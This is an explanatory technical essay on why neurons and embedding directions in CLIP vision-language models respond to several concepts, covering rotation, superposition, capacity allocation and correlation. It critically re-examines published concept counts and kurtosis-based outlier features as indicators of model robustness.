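With strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$, the two coordinates of the network's vector are

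$$y_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

Both coordinates now depend on both concepts. The second coordinate, for example, is 0.71 when either concept appears alone at full strength. Each concept's value can still be recovered exactly, because $a_1 \cdot y = z_1$ and $a_2 \cdot y = z_2$. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) shows this arrangement next to one with overlapping directions, and each neuron receives input from both concepts in both arrangements.

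CLIP's contrastive loss leaves this kind of rotation completely open. Let $Q$ be any rotation of the embedding space, so that $Q^{\top}Q = I$, and apply it to the outputs of both encoders. For an image embedding $f$ and a text embedding $g$,

$$\cos[Qf, Qg] = \frac{f^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,g}{\lVert Qf\rVert\,\lVert Qg\rVert} = \frac{f^{\top}g}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert} = \cos[f, g]$$

Rotating the image and text embeddings by the same matrix $Q$ leaves every cosine in the batch unchanged, and therefore the loss. Both encoders end in a linear map, so multiplying the last matrix of each by $Q$ produces the rotated model. If some CLIP model had a separate axis for every concept, infinitely many others would have the same loss but almost no concepts on an axis.

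Inside the encoders, by contrast, axes can be what Elhage and colleagues call privileged, meaning that something in the architecture treats them specially. A ReLU does this because it sets negative values to zero one neuron at a time, so rotating the vector beforehand would change the output. Goh and colleagues studied neurons that pass through a ReLU and reported that single neurons were easier to interpret than random directions. Their tally therefore can't be applied to the coordinates of the final embedding, where the architecture gives no such reason for concepts to line up with axes.

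Rotation is a poor explanation for some well-known examples. In ResNet-50, one neuron in the penultimate layer responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to hedge mazes and toy terriers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such cases to the freedom to change coordinates. But the activations in that layer are the outputs of a ReLU, so the network can't rotate them freely, and something else probably contributes.

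In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) compared independently trained vision-language models, including OpenAI's CLIP and one trained on LAION. After subtracting the mean from each set of embeddings, they could map one model's image embeddings closely onto another's with a single orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). The same matrix also aligned the text embeddings, which they hadn't used to fit it. This suggests that the models arrange images and texts in much the same way relative to one another but use different coordinates, so which concepts share a coordinate would be largely arbitrary.

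Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, asked whether the embeddings favour any directions at all. They gave each image's vector its own random rotation, which preserves its length but destroys any preference that the images have in common, and compared the result with the original. ImageNet images in CLIP ViT-L/14 had clear preferred directions, and images of white noise had none. Zhao and colleagues then looked for the rotation that gives each image a few large coordinates and many near zero, a method called Varimax. The rotated axes had clearer meanings than the singular vectors of the embeddings they started from. This is what one would expect if rotation caused some of the mixing. Varimax axes are always perpendicular, though, so the method can't pull apart concepts whose directions overlap. (*Conceptualizing Embeddings*, a 2026 paper on vision-language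 embeddings, learns such a rotation by training.)

Arbitrary coordinates are not a problem for the singular vectors of the classifier head, which Crabbé and colleagues used. When $Q$ rotates the embeddings, the head becomes $WQ^{\top}$ and each singular vector $v_i$ becomes $Qv_i$, so the projection $v_i^{\top}h$ doesn't change. But singular vectors can mix concepts in a way of their own. Suppose the head uses two perpendicular concepts equally strongly, and let $r$ measure how similar their effects on the class scores are. Ignoring the rest of the head, the singular vectors are the eigenvectors of

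$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & r\\ r & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and these are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ for every $r$ other than zero. Even $r = 0.01$ turns them the full 45 degrees. The effect weakens if the head relies on one concept much more than the other. With similar weights, though, a singular vector can respond to two concepts that the embedding keeps perfectly separate.

### Crowding and the allocation of capacity

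When there are more concepts than dimensions, no choice of axes can give every concept its own coordinate. Elhage and colleagues define a representation as being in superposition if $A^{\top}A$ has no inverse, where the columns of the matrix $A$ are the concept directions. For the rotated pair above, $A^{\top}A$ is the identity, so the pair is not in superposition. For three concepts in a plane, $A^{\top}A$ has no inverse, so no linear map can recover all three strengths.

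Overlap alone isn't enough for superposition in this sense. Two concept directions in a plane at 60 degrees to each other overlap by one half, so no pair of perpendicular axes aligns with both. At least one coordinate responds to both concepts however the axes are rotated, but the inverse of $A$ still recovers both exactly.

Crowding forces some concepts to share dimensions but doesn't determine which ones. Scherlis and colleagues treat this as a problem of dividing limited capacity among concepts. The capacity of concept $i$, written $C_i$, is the same fraction of a dimension that Elhage and colleagues measured in their toy models. It ranges from 0 for a concept the network ignores to 1 for a concept whose direction is perpendicular to all the others. The capacities can't add up to more than $d$. At the optimum, all concepts that share dimensions would gain equally from a little more capacity.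 A concept whose gain stays above that common level gets a full dimension, and one whose gain never reaches it gets none.

Scherlis and colleagues solved the problem exactly for a small model that has to compute a weighted sum of squared inputs. Each input $x_i$ is one concept, with mean zero, variance one and importance $v_i$. The solution depends on the kurtosis $k$, the average of $x_i^4$, which is high for a concept that is usually absent and occasionally strong. For $k > 3$,

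$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

cut off at 0 and 1, where $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to $d$.

For example, take four concepts with importances 3, 1, 1 and 0.1 in two dimensions, each present in one input in eleven with a random sign. This gives $k = 11$ and $\lambda \approx 1.67$. The most important concept gets a full dimension, the two middle ones get half a dimension each, and the last gets none. If the axes line up with this division, one neuron is monosemantic and the other responds to two concepts. For concepts of this kind, $k$ is 3 or below when each is present in at least a third of inputs. In that case no concepts share a dimension, and the network keeps only the most important concept and one of the middle two.

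This model is much simpler than an image encoder, and its inputs are independent. But it shows that two networks of the same width can differ in polysemanticity because their training data make different concepts common or useful. It also shows why capacity and polysemanticity are separate measurements, since rotation doesn't affect $C_i$. Both concepts in the 45-degree example have full capacity even though both neurons are polysemantic. Scherlis and colleagues mention rotation as another cause of polysemanticity but set it aside.

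### Correlation and shared properties

A direction that carries only one concept sometimes appears to carry two. Suppose half of a set of images are indoors, a fifth of the indoor ones contain a bookshelf, and none of the outdoor ones do. Given one image with a bookshelf and one without, a direction that responds only to "indoor" gives the bookshelf image the higher reading in 78% of cases, counting ties as half. A test for "bookshelf" would find a clear signal. Among indoor images alone, the figure drops to 50%, because the direction contains no information about bookshelves except that they occur indoors.

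"Indoor" and "bookshelf" are related, so it would be a mistake to call this direction polysemantic, but a simple count of the concepts readable from it would include both. Neuroscientists face the same problem with neurons that seem to respond to several aspects of an animal's behaviour. *INTENSE* (2026), a study of recordings from the hippocampus, attributed about 40% of such cases to correlations among the behaviours. That figure doesn't carry over to vision models, but it suggests that correcting for correlated concepts can lower the count substantially.

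The cases can also share a property that the researcher overlooked. Another ResNet-50 neuron responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Clock faces and combination locks both have numbers around a dial, so the neuron may respond to two concepts instead of three.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared how much the active neurons in language models overlap between sentences that share a word but not its meaning ("bank" of a river, "bank" for money) and between sentences that share a meaning but use different words. In all nine models, a shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning. In the paper's dataset of ambiguous words, about 57% of the input pairs behind neurons flagged as polysemantic shared a word. CLIP's image encoders also respond to written words, so the neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip may be responding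 to their similar spelling. Varying spelling and subject independently in images of text would test this.

Correlation can cause real mixing as well. In toy models with limited capacity, concepts that occur together merge into a single direction, and neither can then be read without the other. The tools for finding concepts can also introduce mixing. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that units of sparse autoencoders become polysemantic when concepts often occur together, even if the concepts are uncorrelated. For example, two concepts that each appear independently in half of all images are uncorrelated, but they appear together in a quarter of the images. Because this result concerns what the autoencoder learns, a polysemantic unit in it doesn't prove that the model itself has a mixed direction.

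### Accidents of initialisation

A network may also mix concepts because of its random starting weights, which place some neurons close to several concepts at once. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) summarises work by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every concept.

Concepts can end up sharing a neuron even when a network has neurons to spare. If each of 100 concepts is assigned to whichever of 1,000 neurons started closest to it, and all neurons are equally likely, each pair of concepts has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. There are 4,950 pairs, so about five will share a neuron on average, even though giving every concept its own neuron would leave 900 unused. Doubling the number of neurons only halves the expected number of shared pairs. Real training is more complicated, since training can separate concepts if sharing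 hurts the network's performance enough.

Neurons can also come to encode several quantities because mixed arrangements vastly outnumber pure ones when nothing in the task favours either. *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes this happening in networks that keep several running totals at once, with each neuron encoding several of the totals. The loss used to train a CLIP model similarly favours neither arrangement in the final embedding. Other parts of training may still favour particular axes, and some CLIP models do have single coordinates with exceptionally large activations.

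### Telling the causes apart

The images that activate a neuron most strongly can look the same whatever causes it to respond to several concepts. Changing the test images, the axes or the training run should produce different results depending on the cause.

| Cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Rotation | A single rotation, fitted on some images, gives each concept its own coordinate on new images |
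| Crowding | No linear map recovers all the concepts, a nonlinear decoder that assumes sparsity recovers many more, and a wider layer has fewer mixtures |
| Allocation by importance | Making a concept more useful or more common in training moves it from a shared direction to its own |
| Correlation | The response to one concept disappears when the other is held constant, for example among indoor images only |
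| Accident of initialisation | Concepts share a neuron although the layer has room, and a new random start pairs different concepts |

The check for correlation comes first because it needs only suitable images, not access to training. For a neuron that responds to cats and cars, the check is to show it a cat without a car, which feature visualisation in effect did. Retraining from a new random start can't by itself distinguish an accident from rotation, because under either cause it would change which concepts share a coordinate. Turning the axes will separate the concepts if rotation is the cause, but not if both are represented by exactly the same neuron and no others, because they then have the same direction.

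Outsiders can't retrain OpenAI's CLIP models from a new initialisation because they don't have the training data, but they can compare them with other CLIP models. To the extent that the single orthogonal map found by Gupta and colleagues holds, the angles between concepts are nearly the same across models. If two concept directions overlap in several models, the overlap is unlikely to be an accident of one initialisation. A mixture that appears only in one model's coordinates is what we would expect if the models differ by a rotation.

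Crowding is the hardest cause to confirm, because the evidence for it is partly a failure to find a rotation that separates the concepts. If a researcher tests a few hundred named concepts and finds no such rotation, the space may be crowded, but the search may also have missed the right rotation, or the network may divide up images in ways that don't match the names.

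## Counting concepts in robust and non-robust models

*Robust Multimodal Models Have Outlier Features and Encode More Concepts* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) reported that robust models represent more concepts than other models, and called a high concept count a signature of robustness. If this pattern held, counting concepts could identify robust models without any shifted test images. The version published in 2024 as *Interpreting CLIP* withdrew the claim because a few newly added models broke the pattern.

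### The test for a concept

Counting concepts requires images with known contents. Crabbé and colleagues used Broden, the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset", which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Network Dissection* (2017). They merged five image collections and matched the labels so that each corresponds to an English word. Broden contains 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts: scenes (street), objects (flower), parts of objects (headboard), textures (swirly), colours (pink) and materials (metal). Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, and most others to individual pixels. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

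For each concept, Crabbé and colleagues took images that contain it (positives) and an equal number that don't (negatives). They projected each image's embedding $h$ onto a singular direction $v_i$ of the classifier head and ranked the images by $v_i^{\top}h$. If the direction carries the concept, the positives should come first. Average precision measures how close the ranking is to this ideal. With $n$ positives, of which the $k$-th has $f_k$ negatives ranked above it,

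$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{k}{k+f_k}$$

Average precision is 1 when a direction separates the concept perfectly and about 0.5 when the direction has nothing to do with the concept. Crabbé and colleagues count a concept as encoded in a direction if its average precision is at least 0.9. They report that a threshold of 0.85 leads to the same conclusions.

Average precision depends mostly on the top of the ranking. With ten positives and ten negatives, a single negative in first place lowers it to 0.80, even if the rest of the ranking is perfect. But if two of the positives rank below nine of the negatives, the score is still 0.90. A direction can therefore pass the test while missing a fifth of the images that show the concept.

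Two figures then summarise a model. One is the number of unique concepts, meaning those that pass on at least one direction. The other is the average number of concepts that pass on each direction, which Crabbé and colleagues call polysemanticity:

$$N = \left|\{c : \mathrm{AP}_i^c \geq 0.9 \text{ for some } i\}\right|, \qquad P = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\{c : \mathrm{AP}_i^c \geq 0.9\}\right|$$

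$P$ is a substitute for judging by eye whether the images that activate each direction show unrelated things. Inspecting them all would take far too long, since each model has several hundred directions.

### What the counts were

The preprint covers 12 zero-shot CLIP models with four types of image encoder. Crabbé and colleagues compared each with a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet and with a model of the same architecture trained from scratch on ImageNet's labels. The table gives the number of unique concepts for five of the 12.

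| Encoder and CLIP training data | Zero-shot CLIP | Fine-tuned on ImageNet | Supervised on ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, OpenAI | 507 | 311 | 418 |
| ResNet50, YFCC-15M | 652 | 602 | 418 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 689 | 557 | 559 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 702 | 555 | 635 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 733 | 582 | 635 |

All twelve zero-shot models have more concepts than their fine-tuned and supervised counterparts, but the lists overlap heavily. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, 516 concepts pass in all three versions of the model and 77 pass only in the zero-shot one. For its ResNet50, 105 concepts pass only in the zero-shot version. Most concepts in the fine-tuned models also appear in the zero-shot models, so fine-tuning seems to remove more concepts than it adds.

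The number of concepts per direction varies much more than the number of unique concepts, from 3.0 for OpenAI's ResNet50 to 16.0 for the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B. The next table lists it with effective robustness for six of the zero-shot models. The last column, $Pd/N$, is calculated from the other figures and is the average number of directions on which a counted concept passes.

| Zero-shot model | Effective robustness | Embedding width | Unique concepts | Concepts per direction | Directions per concept |
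|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, YFCC-15M | 7 points | 1,024 | 652 | 6.4 | 10 |
| ResNet50, CC-12M | 14 points | 1,024 | 647 | 5.3 | 8 |
| ResNet50, OpenAI | 21 points | 1,024 | 507 | 3.0 | 6 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 27 points | 512 | 672 | 11.1 | 8 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 31 points | 512 | 702 | 14.5 | 11 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 26 points | 512 | 733 | 16.0 | 11 |

None of the preprint's encoders is larger than a ViT-B/16, and the counts may not carry over to larger or newer encoders such as SigLIP 2.

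### How the conclusion changed

In the preprint, the models with high concept counts were robust and had last been trained on images with captions. The models with low counts were less robust and had last been trained on ImageNet's labels. Because the two groups differed in both robustness and training, the main comparison could not show which difference mattered for the counts.

The published version added three CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, the set of ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr text. These models learn from captions but have little or no effective robustness. Crabbé and colleagues found that two of them average 10.5 concepts per direction and the third averages 4.5. All three have more than OpenAI's ResNet50, which averages 3.0 and has an effective robustness of 21 points. The higher two are close to the ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B, which averages 11.1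 and has an effective robustness of 27 points. In the published version, Crabbé and colleagues therefore say that they did not find the number of unique concepts to be an indicator of robustness. They suggest that the number has more to do with language supervision.

The preprint's own figures already gave reason to doubt that more robust models have more concepts. Fine-tuned CLIP models keep part of their robustness, but in nine of the twelve cases they have fewer concepts than models trained on ImageNet from scratch. For example, OpenAI's ResNet50 has 311 concepts and 8 points of effective robustness after fine-tuning, while the supervised ResNet50 has 418 concepts and less than one point.

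Among the three zero-shot ResNet50 models, as effective robustness rises from 7 to 14 to 21 points, the number of concepts per direction falls from 6.4 to 5.3 to 3.0, and the number of unique concepts from 652 to 647 to 507. Both trends are opposite to the original claim, and the two ResNet101 models show the same reversal. Five models are too few to establish that robustness lowers the counts, but they do show that the counts can't be used to rank CLIP models by robustness. The four ViT-B/16 models fit the original claim slightly better, since the least robust of them also has the fewest concepts, but the one with the most concepts is only third in robustness.

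The preprint also had a more persuasive piece of evidence, which came from blending models. If $\theta_0$ are the weights of a zero-shot model and $\theta_1$ those of its fine-tuned copy, then

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

gives a series of models in between. For the OpenAI and LAION models, effective robustness and the number of unique concepts both declined gradually as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. For the YFCC and CC-12M models, robustness first rose and peaked at $\alpha = 0.4$, and the concept count dropped substantially only after that point. An appendix of the published version still calls the count a good proxy for how a given model's robustness evolves.

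This is compatible with the withdrawal, because following one model through fine-tuning differs from comparing models with different training. Many properties of a network change together as its weights move from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, and any of them could correlate with robustness during fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tunes a CLIP model could still treat a sudden loss of concepts as a reason to test it on shifted images, but the concept count is of little use for judging an unfamiliar model.

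### Is it language supervision?

The new explanation fits both the ImageNet-Captions models and the drop after fine-tuning on labels. But captions can account for only part of the count, because the supervised ViT-B/16 was trained without captions and still has 635 concepts. Its four CLIP counterparts have 672 to 733, or 6% to 15% more. The difference is larger for ResNet50, where the CLIP models have 21% to 56% more concepts than the supervised one.

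Differences among the CLIP ResNet50 models complicate the comparison. OpenAI's model and the one trained on YFCC-15M both learned from captions, yet they differ by 145 concepts, more than the 89 that separate OpenAI's model from the supervised one. Something besides the presence of captions has a large effect. Overall accuracy doesn't explain it either, since the YFCC model scores 32% on ImageNet and OpenAI's scores 60%.

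NoCLIP at first looks like a direct counterexample. Fang and colleagues trained this model on the YFCC-15M images alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier with labels taken from the captions. Crabbé and colleagues measured an effective robustness of 4 points and 621 unique concepts, which they described as fairly high. In the preprint, they used NoCLIP to show that the proposed signatures might extend to models without a text encoder. They left it out of the published version, although it is also relevant to the new explanation.

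According to the preprint, NoCLIP is a ViT-B/16, so it should be compared with other ViT-B/16 models. Its 621 concepts are slightly fewer than the supervised model's 635 and well below the 672 to 733 of the CLIP models, which is about what one would expect from a model without language supervision. But NoCLIP had already been fine-tuned on labels, and that step lowered the counts of the CLIP ViT-B/16 models by 98 to 174, so its count may have been higher before fine-tuning. The preprint's pool doesn't include the natural comparison, a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on the same YFCC images.

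NoCLIP therefore rules out a strong form of the language explanation, in which captions are necessary for a high concept count. A weaker form, in which captions add some concepts to those a model would learn anyway, remains plausible.

Even the ImageNet-Captions models don't isolate the effect of language. They differ from the supervised models in text, loss function and number of images, since ImageNet-Captions covers fewer than half of ImageNet's training photographs. The CLIP model that Fang and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet with template sentences would make a useful test, because it has a text encoder and the contrastive loss but its sentences contain nothing beyond the class name. A high count in that model would suggest that the loss or the text encoder is responsible, and a low count would suggest that the richer content of real captions is.

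### One property, many concepts

A count of passed tests is only as informative as a single pass, and a direction can pass because it responds to something broader, as "indoor" did for bookshelves. How easily this happens depends on the negatives. Suppose a direction responds only to bedrooms, every headboard in the dataset is in a bedroom, and a share $q$ of the images without a headboard also show a bedroom. If the high-scoring images are otherwise in random order, precision stays near

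$$\frac{1}{1+q}$$

throughout the ranking. This is at least 0.9 as long as $q$ is no more than one ninth. The direction would then pass for "headboard", and in the same way for other objects that occur only in bedrooms. Balancing the number of positives and negatives does nothing to prevent this.

The problem is especially likely to affect Broden's textures. They come from a separate collection, the Describable Textures Dataset, and have one label for the whole image, while most other images show scenes or objects. If one negative in ten is also a texture picture, a direction that recognises texture pictures in general has a precision of about 0.91 for each texture. It would be counted as encoding "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated" at once. These are the three concepts with the highest average precision on the direction that matters most to the classifier head in both of OpenAI's ViT-B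 models. That direction may well respond to patterns of holes and dots, as Crabbé and colleagues suggest. Testing it on texture pictures alone would show whether it distinguishes one texture from another.

Crabbé and colleagues conclude that the models are highly polysemantic, arguing that a direction often counts as encoding more than ten concepts and that Broden has no duplicate concepts. Broden does have near-duplicates, however. On the corresponding direction of OpenAI's ResNet101, the top two concepts are "moon bounce" and "inflatable bounce game", which are two names for the same thing. One direction of a fine-tuned ResNet101 counts as encoding "pantry" twice, under two labels, one of which apparently refers to the scene. The same direction counts as encoding "chapel", with an average precision of 1. A chapel has little in common with a pantry, so some of the mixing is probably real.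 The average of 10 or 16 concepts per direction includes both near-duplicates and unrelated concepts without distinguishing between them.

### Why concepts pass on eleven directions

In the LAION-2B model, each counted concept qualifies on about eleven singular directions on average ($16 \times 512 / 733 \approx 11.2$), whereas it would qualify on exactly one if each concept had a direction to itself. Counting each concept only on its best direction would lower the average from 16 concepts per direction to 1.4.

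Some of this repetition can arise from a concept with a single direction of its own that doesn't line up with the singular vectors. Measure the gap between the average projections of positives and negatives in standard deviations, and assume that the projections are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. An average precision of 0.9 then requires a gap of 1.8. Now let a concept have a gap of $D$ along its own direction, and let that direction lie at equal angles to $m$ singular vectors. If the variation within each group is equal and independent across these singular vectors, the gap along each of them is $D/\sqrt{m}$. To pass on all eleven, the concept needs

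$$D \geq 1.8\sqrt{11} \approx 6.0$$

Positives and negatives hardly ever overlap when they are six standard deviations apart. Such a gap is plausible for a distinctive scene such as a tennis court, but less plausible for most of the 733 concepts. Broad directions like the bedroom one probably also contribute, because several of them can be mistaken for directions that represent the same object.

The count can also miss a concept that a probe fitted to the whole embedding would find easily. A concept with a gap of four standard deviations along its own direction is almost perfectly readable from the embedding. But if that direction lies equally between six singular vectors, the gap along each is only 1.6 standard deviations, so the concept fails every test.

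The number of concepts a model appears to have depends on which directions one tests. Crabbé and colleagues repeated the count for OpenAI's models using the embedding coordinates instead of the singular vectors.

| OpenAI model | Zero-shot, singular vectors | Zero-shot, coordinates | Fine-tuned, singular vectors | Fine-tuned, coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 507 | 395 | 311 | 331 |
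| ResNet101 | 489 | 389 | 323 | 331 |
| ViT-B/16 | 702 | 648 | 555 | 550 |
| ViT-B/32 | 689 | 638 | 557 | 528 |

The zero-shot ResNet50 loses 112 concepts when the axes change, though its embeddings stay the same. Its lead over the fine-tuned version shrinks from 196 concepts to 64, and that of the ResNet101 from 166 to 58. The vision transformers keep most of their lead. Crabbé and colleagues take the result as support for their comparison, and zero-shot models do come out ahead under both choices of axes. Checking both matters because the singular vectors of a zero-shot head come from text embeddings, which could have favoured concepts that have names. But about two thirds of the zero-shot ResNets' original lead comes from how well the chosen directions line up with the concepts.

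### The role of chance

When there are hundreds of directions to choose from, some concepts will pass by luck, especially those with few images. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of Broden that keeps only labels with at least ten samples. The smallest balanced test therefore has ten positives and ten negatives, or fewer if part of the data was set aside.

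Twenty images of which ten are positive can appear in $\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$ different orders of positives and negatives. An average precision of 0.9 or more occurs in 249 of them. A direction unrelated to the concept thus passes with probability 0.0013, and the probability that at least one of 512 independent directions passes is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{249}{184{,}756}\right)^{512} \approx 0.50$$

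If a concept has ten images and the model doesn't represent it at all, it would still have an even chance of being counted with 512 directions. With 1,024 directions, as in the CLIP ResNet50 models, the probability rises to about 0.75. Perfect separation is much less likely, with a probability of about 0.003 for 512 directions.

The probability of a false pass depends heavily on the number of images. With five on each side, 8 of the 252 possible orders pass, so at least one of the 512 directions would almost certainly pass by chance, and the probability that at least one would separate the images perfectly is 0.87. With 15 images on each side, the probability of any false pass falls to a few percent, and with 20 it is well below one percent. Chance is therefore a concern for Broden's rarest concepts but negligible for common ones such as colours. In a real model the projections are not fully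 independent, which would reduce the number of false passes somewhat.

Crabbé and colleagues report no random baseline, but one would be easy to obtain by shuffling the concept labels among the images and counting again. This would show how many concepts pass by chance. A second baseline could replace the singular vectors with random directions, to test whether several concepts pass for almost any direction in these embeddings or only for the singular vectors.

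Chance doesn't explain the main comparison. A zero-shot model and its fine-tuned copy have equally many directions, so if Crabbé and colleagues tested them on the same images, false passes should raise both counts by similar amounts. The supervised vision transformers have more directions that could pass by chance, since a standard ViT-B classifier uses 768 coordinates and CLIP's embedding has 512, but their counts are still lower. Chance also can't explain concepts that pass on eleven directions, because even the rarest concept would pass on only 0.7 unrelated directions on average. The absolute counts, which an argument about superposition needs, are less certain.

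### Does a count above the width show superposition?

The highest count in the study is 733 concepts in 512 dimensions, or 1.4 concepts per dimension. OpenAI's two ResNets have fewer concepts than dimensions, with 507 in 1,024 for the ResNet50 and 489 in 512 for the ResNet101. If the count measured superposition directly, these ResNets would have none, and the vision transformers would have only a little.

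Neither conclusion is safe, because the number of readable labels can exceed the number of concept directions. "Moon bounce" and "inflatable bounce game" add two to the total but may share one direction, and a headboard may be readable only from the bedroom around it. Excluding just 222 such labels from the 733 would bring the total below 512.

Conversely, a count below the width doesn't rule out superposition, because Broden covers only a small sample of what these models represent. It has no labels for individual people, brands or written words, for example, while CLIP has neurons that respond to Spider-Man and Donald Trump. Because Broden has only 1,197 concepts, the count can't exceed about 2.3 concepts per dimension in a model of width 512, or 1.2 in one of width 1,024. To test for superposition by counting, the list would have to be much longer, and the test would have to show that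 each concept has a direction that the others don't account for.

### A score without a fixed list of concepts

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoE*, avoid a fixed list by letting a language model describe what each channel of a network responds to. They take the 15 image patches most relevant to a channel and have GPT-4o describe each patch in three words, with a preference for words that fit at least five patches. A smaller language model then merges words with the same meaning. If word $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the descriptions and there are $m$ different words, the score is

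$$H = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log p_i}{\log m}$$

If a channel has fewer than 15 different words, Yu and colleagues pad the list to 15 with dummy words that each count once. The score is 1 when all words are equally common and lower when a few dominate. A channel whose 15 patches all get the same three words still scores 0.70, so the useful range is narrow. One channel with many pictures of sharks and water scores 0.81, and another with more varied patches scores 0.95.

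Yu and colleagues compared the score with human judgement on 300 pairs of channels. People and the score agreed on which channel was more polysemantic in 75% of the pairs; guessing would give about 50%. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of polysemanticity. The score rises with the variety of words, whether or not they are related, so "shark", "water" and "blue" count as three meanings even when they describe a single picture.

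By this measure, the image encoder of a CLIP ResNet50 is more polysemantic than a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training data cover many more categories, so each channel has to represent more of them. But they also point out that the patches came from ImageNet's validation images, which are out of distribution for CLIP. Fifteen ImageNet patches may not represent what a CLIP channel responds to. If a channel responded only to comic-book heroes, the language model would have to describe whichever ImageNet patches activated it most, and these could look unrelated. Repeating the comparison with patches from a web-scale collection would show how much of the difference is due to the choice of images.

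The scores also depend on how patches are selected. Larger ResNets scored higher than smaller ones when Yu and colleagues selected patches by relevance, which traces how much a channel contributes to the output, but lower when they selected the patches that activate a channel most strongly. They prefer the relevance method because earlier work found it more faithful to the network. Still, if the ranking of ordinary ResNets can reverse with the method, comparing one CLIP model with one ImageNet model gives weak evidence about robust models in general.

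## Outlier features and what they say about robustness

Crabbé and colleagues dropped the concept count as a sign of robustness but kept outlier features, which are a few coordinates of the embedding that are far larger than the rest. They found these features in the zero-shot CLIP models they studied. In the published version, they still take them as an indication of robustness, because they found them only in robust models, even after adding the three CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions. If that held in general, researchers could identify a robust model using only ordinary photographs.

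### Activation kurtosis

Activation kurtosis measures how far a few extreme coordinates dominate an embedding. For an embedding $h$ with $d$ coordinates, let $\mu$ be their mean and $s$ their standard deviation. Then

$$\mathrm{kurt}(h) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{s}\right)^4$$

and Crabbé and colleagues average this over the ImageNet test images. Because of the fourth power, a coordinate two standard deviations from the mean adds 16 to the sum, and one at ten standard deviations adds 10,000.

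Ten coordinates, five equal to 1 and five equal to −1, have mean 0, standard deviation 1, and kurtosis 1. Changing one of the 1s to 5 and one of the −1s to −5 raises the variance to 5.8 and the average fourth power to 125.8, so the kurtosis rises to $125.8/5.8^2 \approx 3.7$.

The reference value is 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why an embedding should have a kurtosis close to 3 if its axes have no special role. Each concept then has a random direction, and the coordinates of a random direction in a large space look like independent draws from a normal distribution. The sum of several such directions also has normally distributed coordinates. In a language model with 200 million parameters, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah measured values far above 3, and a random rotation of the same activations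 lowered the kurtosis to almost exactly 3. A kurtosis well above 3 shows that some axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out special axes.

The table gives the kurtosis for eight of the twelve CLIP models in the preprint, with the effective robustness of the zero-shot version.

| Encoder and CLIP training data | Effective robustness, zero-shot | Kurtosis, zero-shot | Kurtosis, fine-tuned on ImageNet | Kurtosis, supervised on ImageNet only |
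|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, OpenAI | 21 points | 73.6 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| ResNet50, YFCC-15M | 7 points | 8.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| ResNet101, OpenAI | 24 points | 32.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 31 points | 81.0 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 24 points | 10.9 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 24 points | 74.6 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 24 points | 19.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 27 points | 12.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

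A kurtosis of 81 doesn't determine how many outliers there are or how large they are. If 511 of the 512 coordinates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a single remaining coordinate of about 18 is enough to produce that value. Six coordinates of 100 each, with the other 506 following the same distribution, would produce nearly the same kurtosis.

### Whether outliers track robustness

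Within this pool, outliers separate zero-shot models from the others perfectly. The lowest kurtosis of any zero-shot model is 7.3, and the highest of any fine-tuned or supervised model is 4.6. Crabbé and colleagues also tested two CoCa models, which learn to write captions as well as match them to images. Fine-tuning lowered their kurtosis too, from 12.0 to 3.6 in one and from 15.5 to 4.6 in the other.

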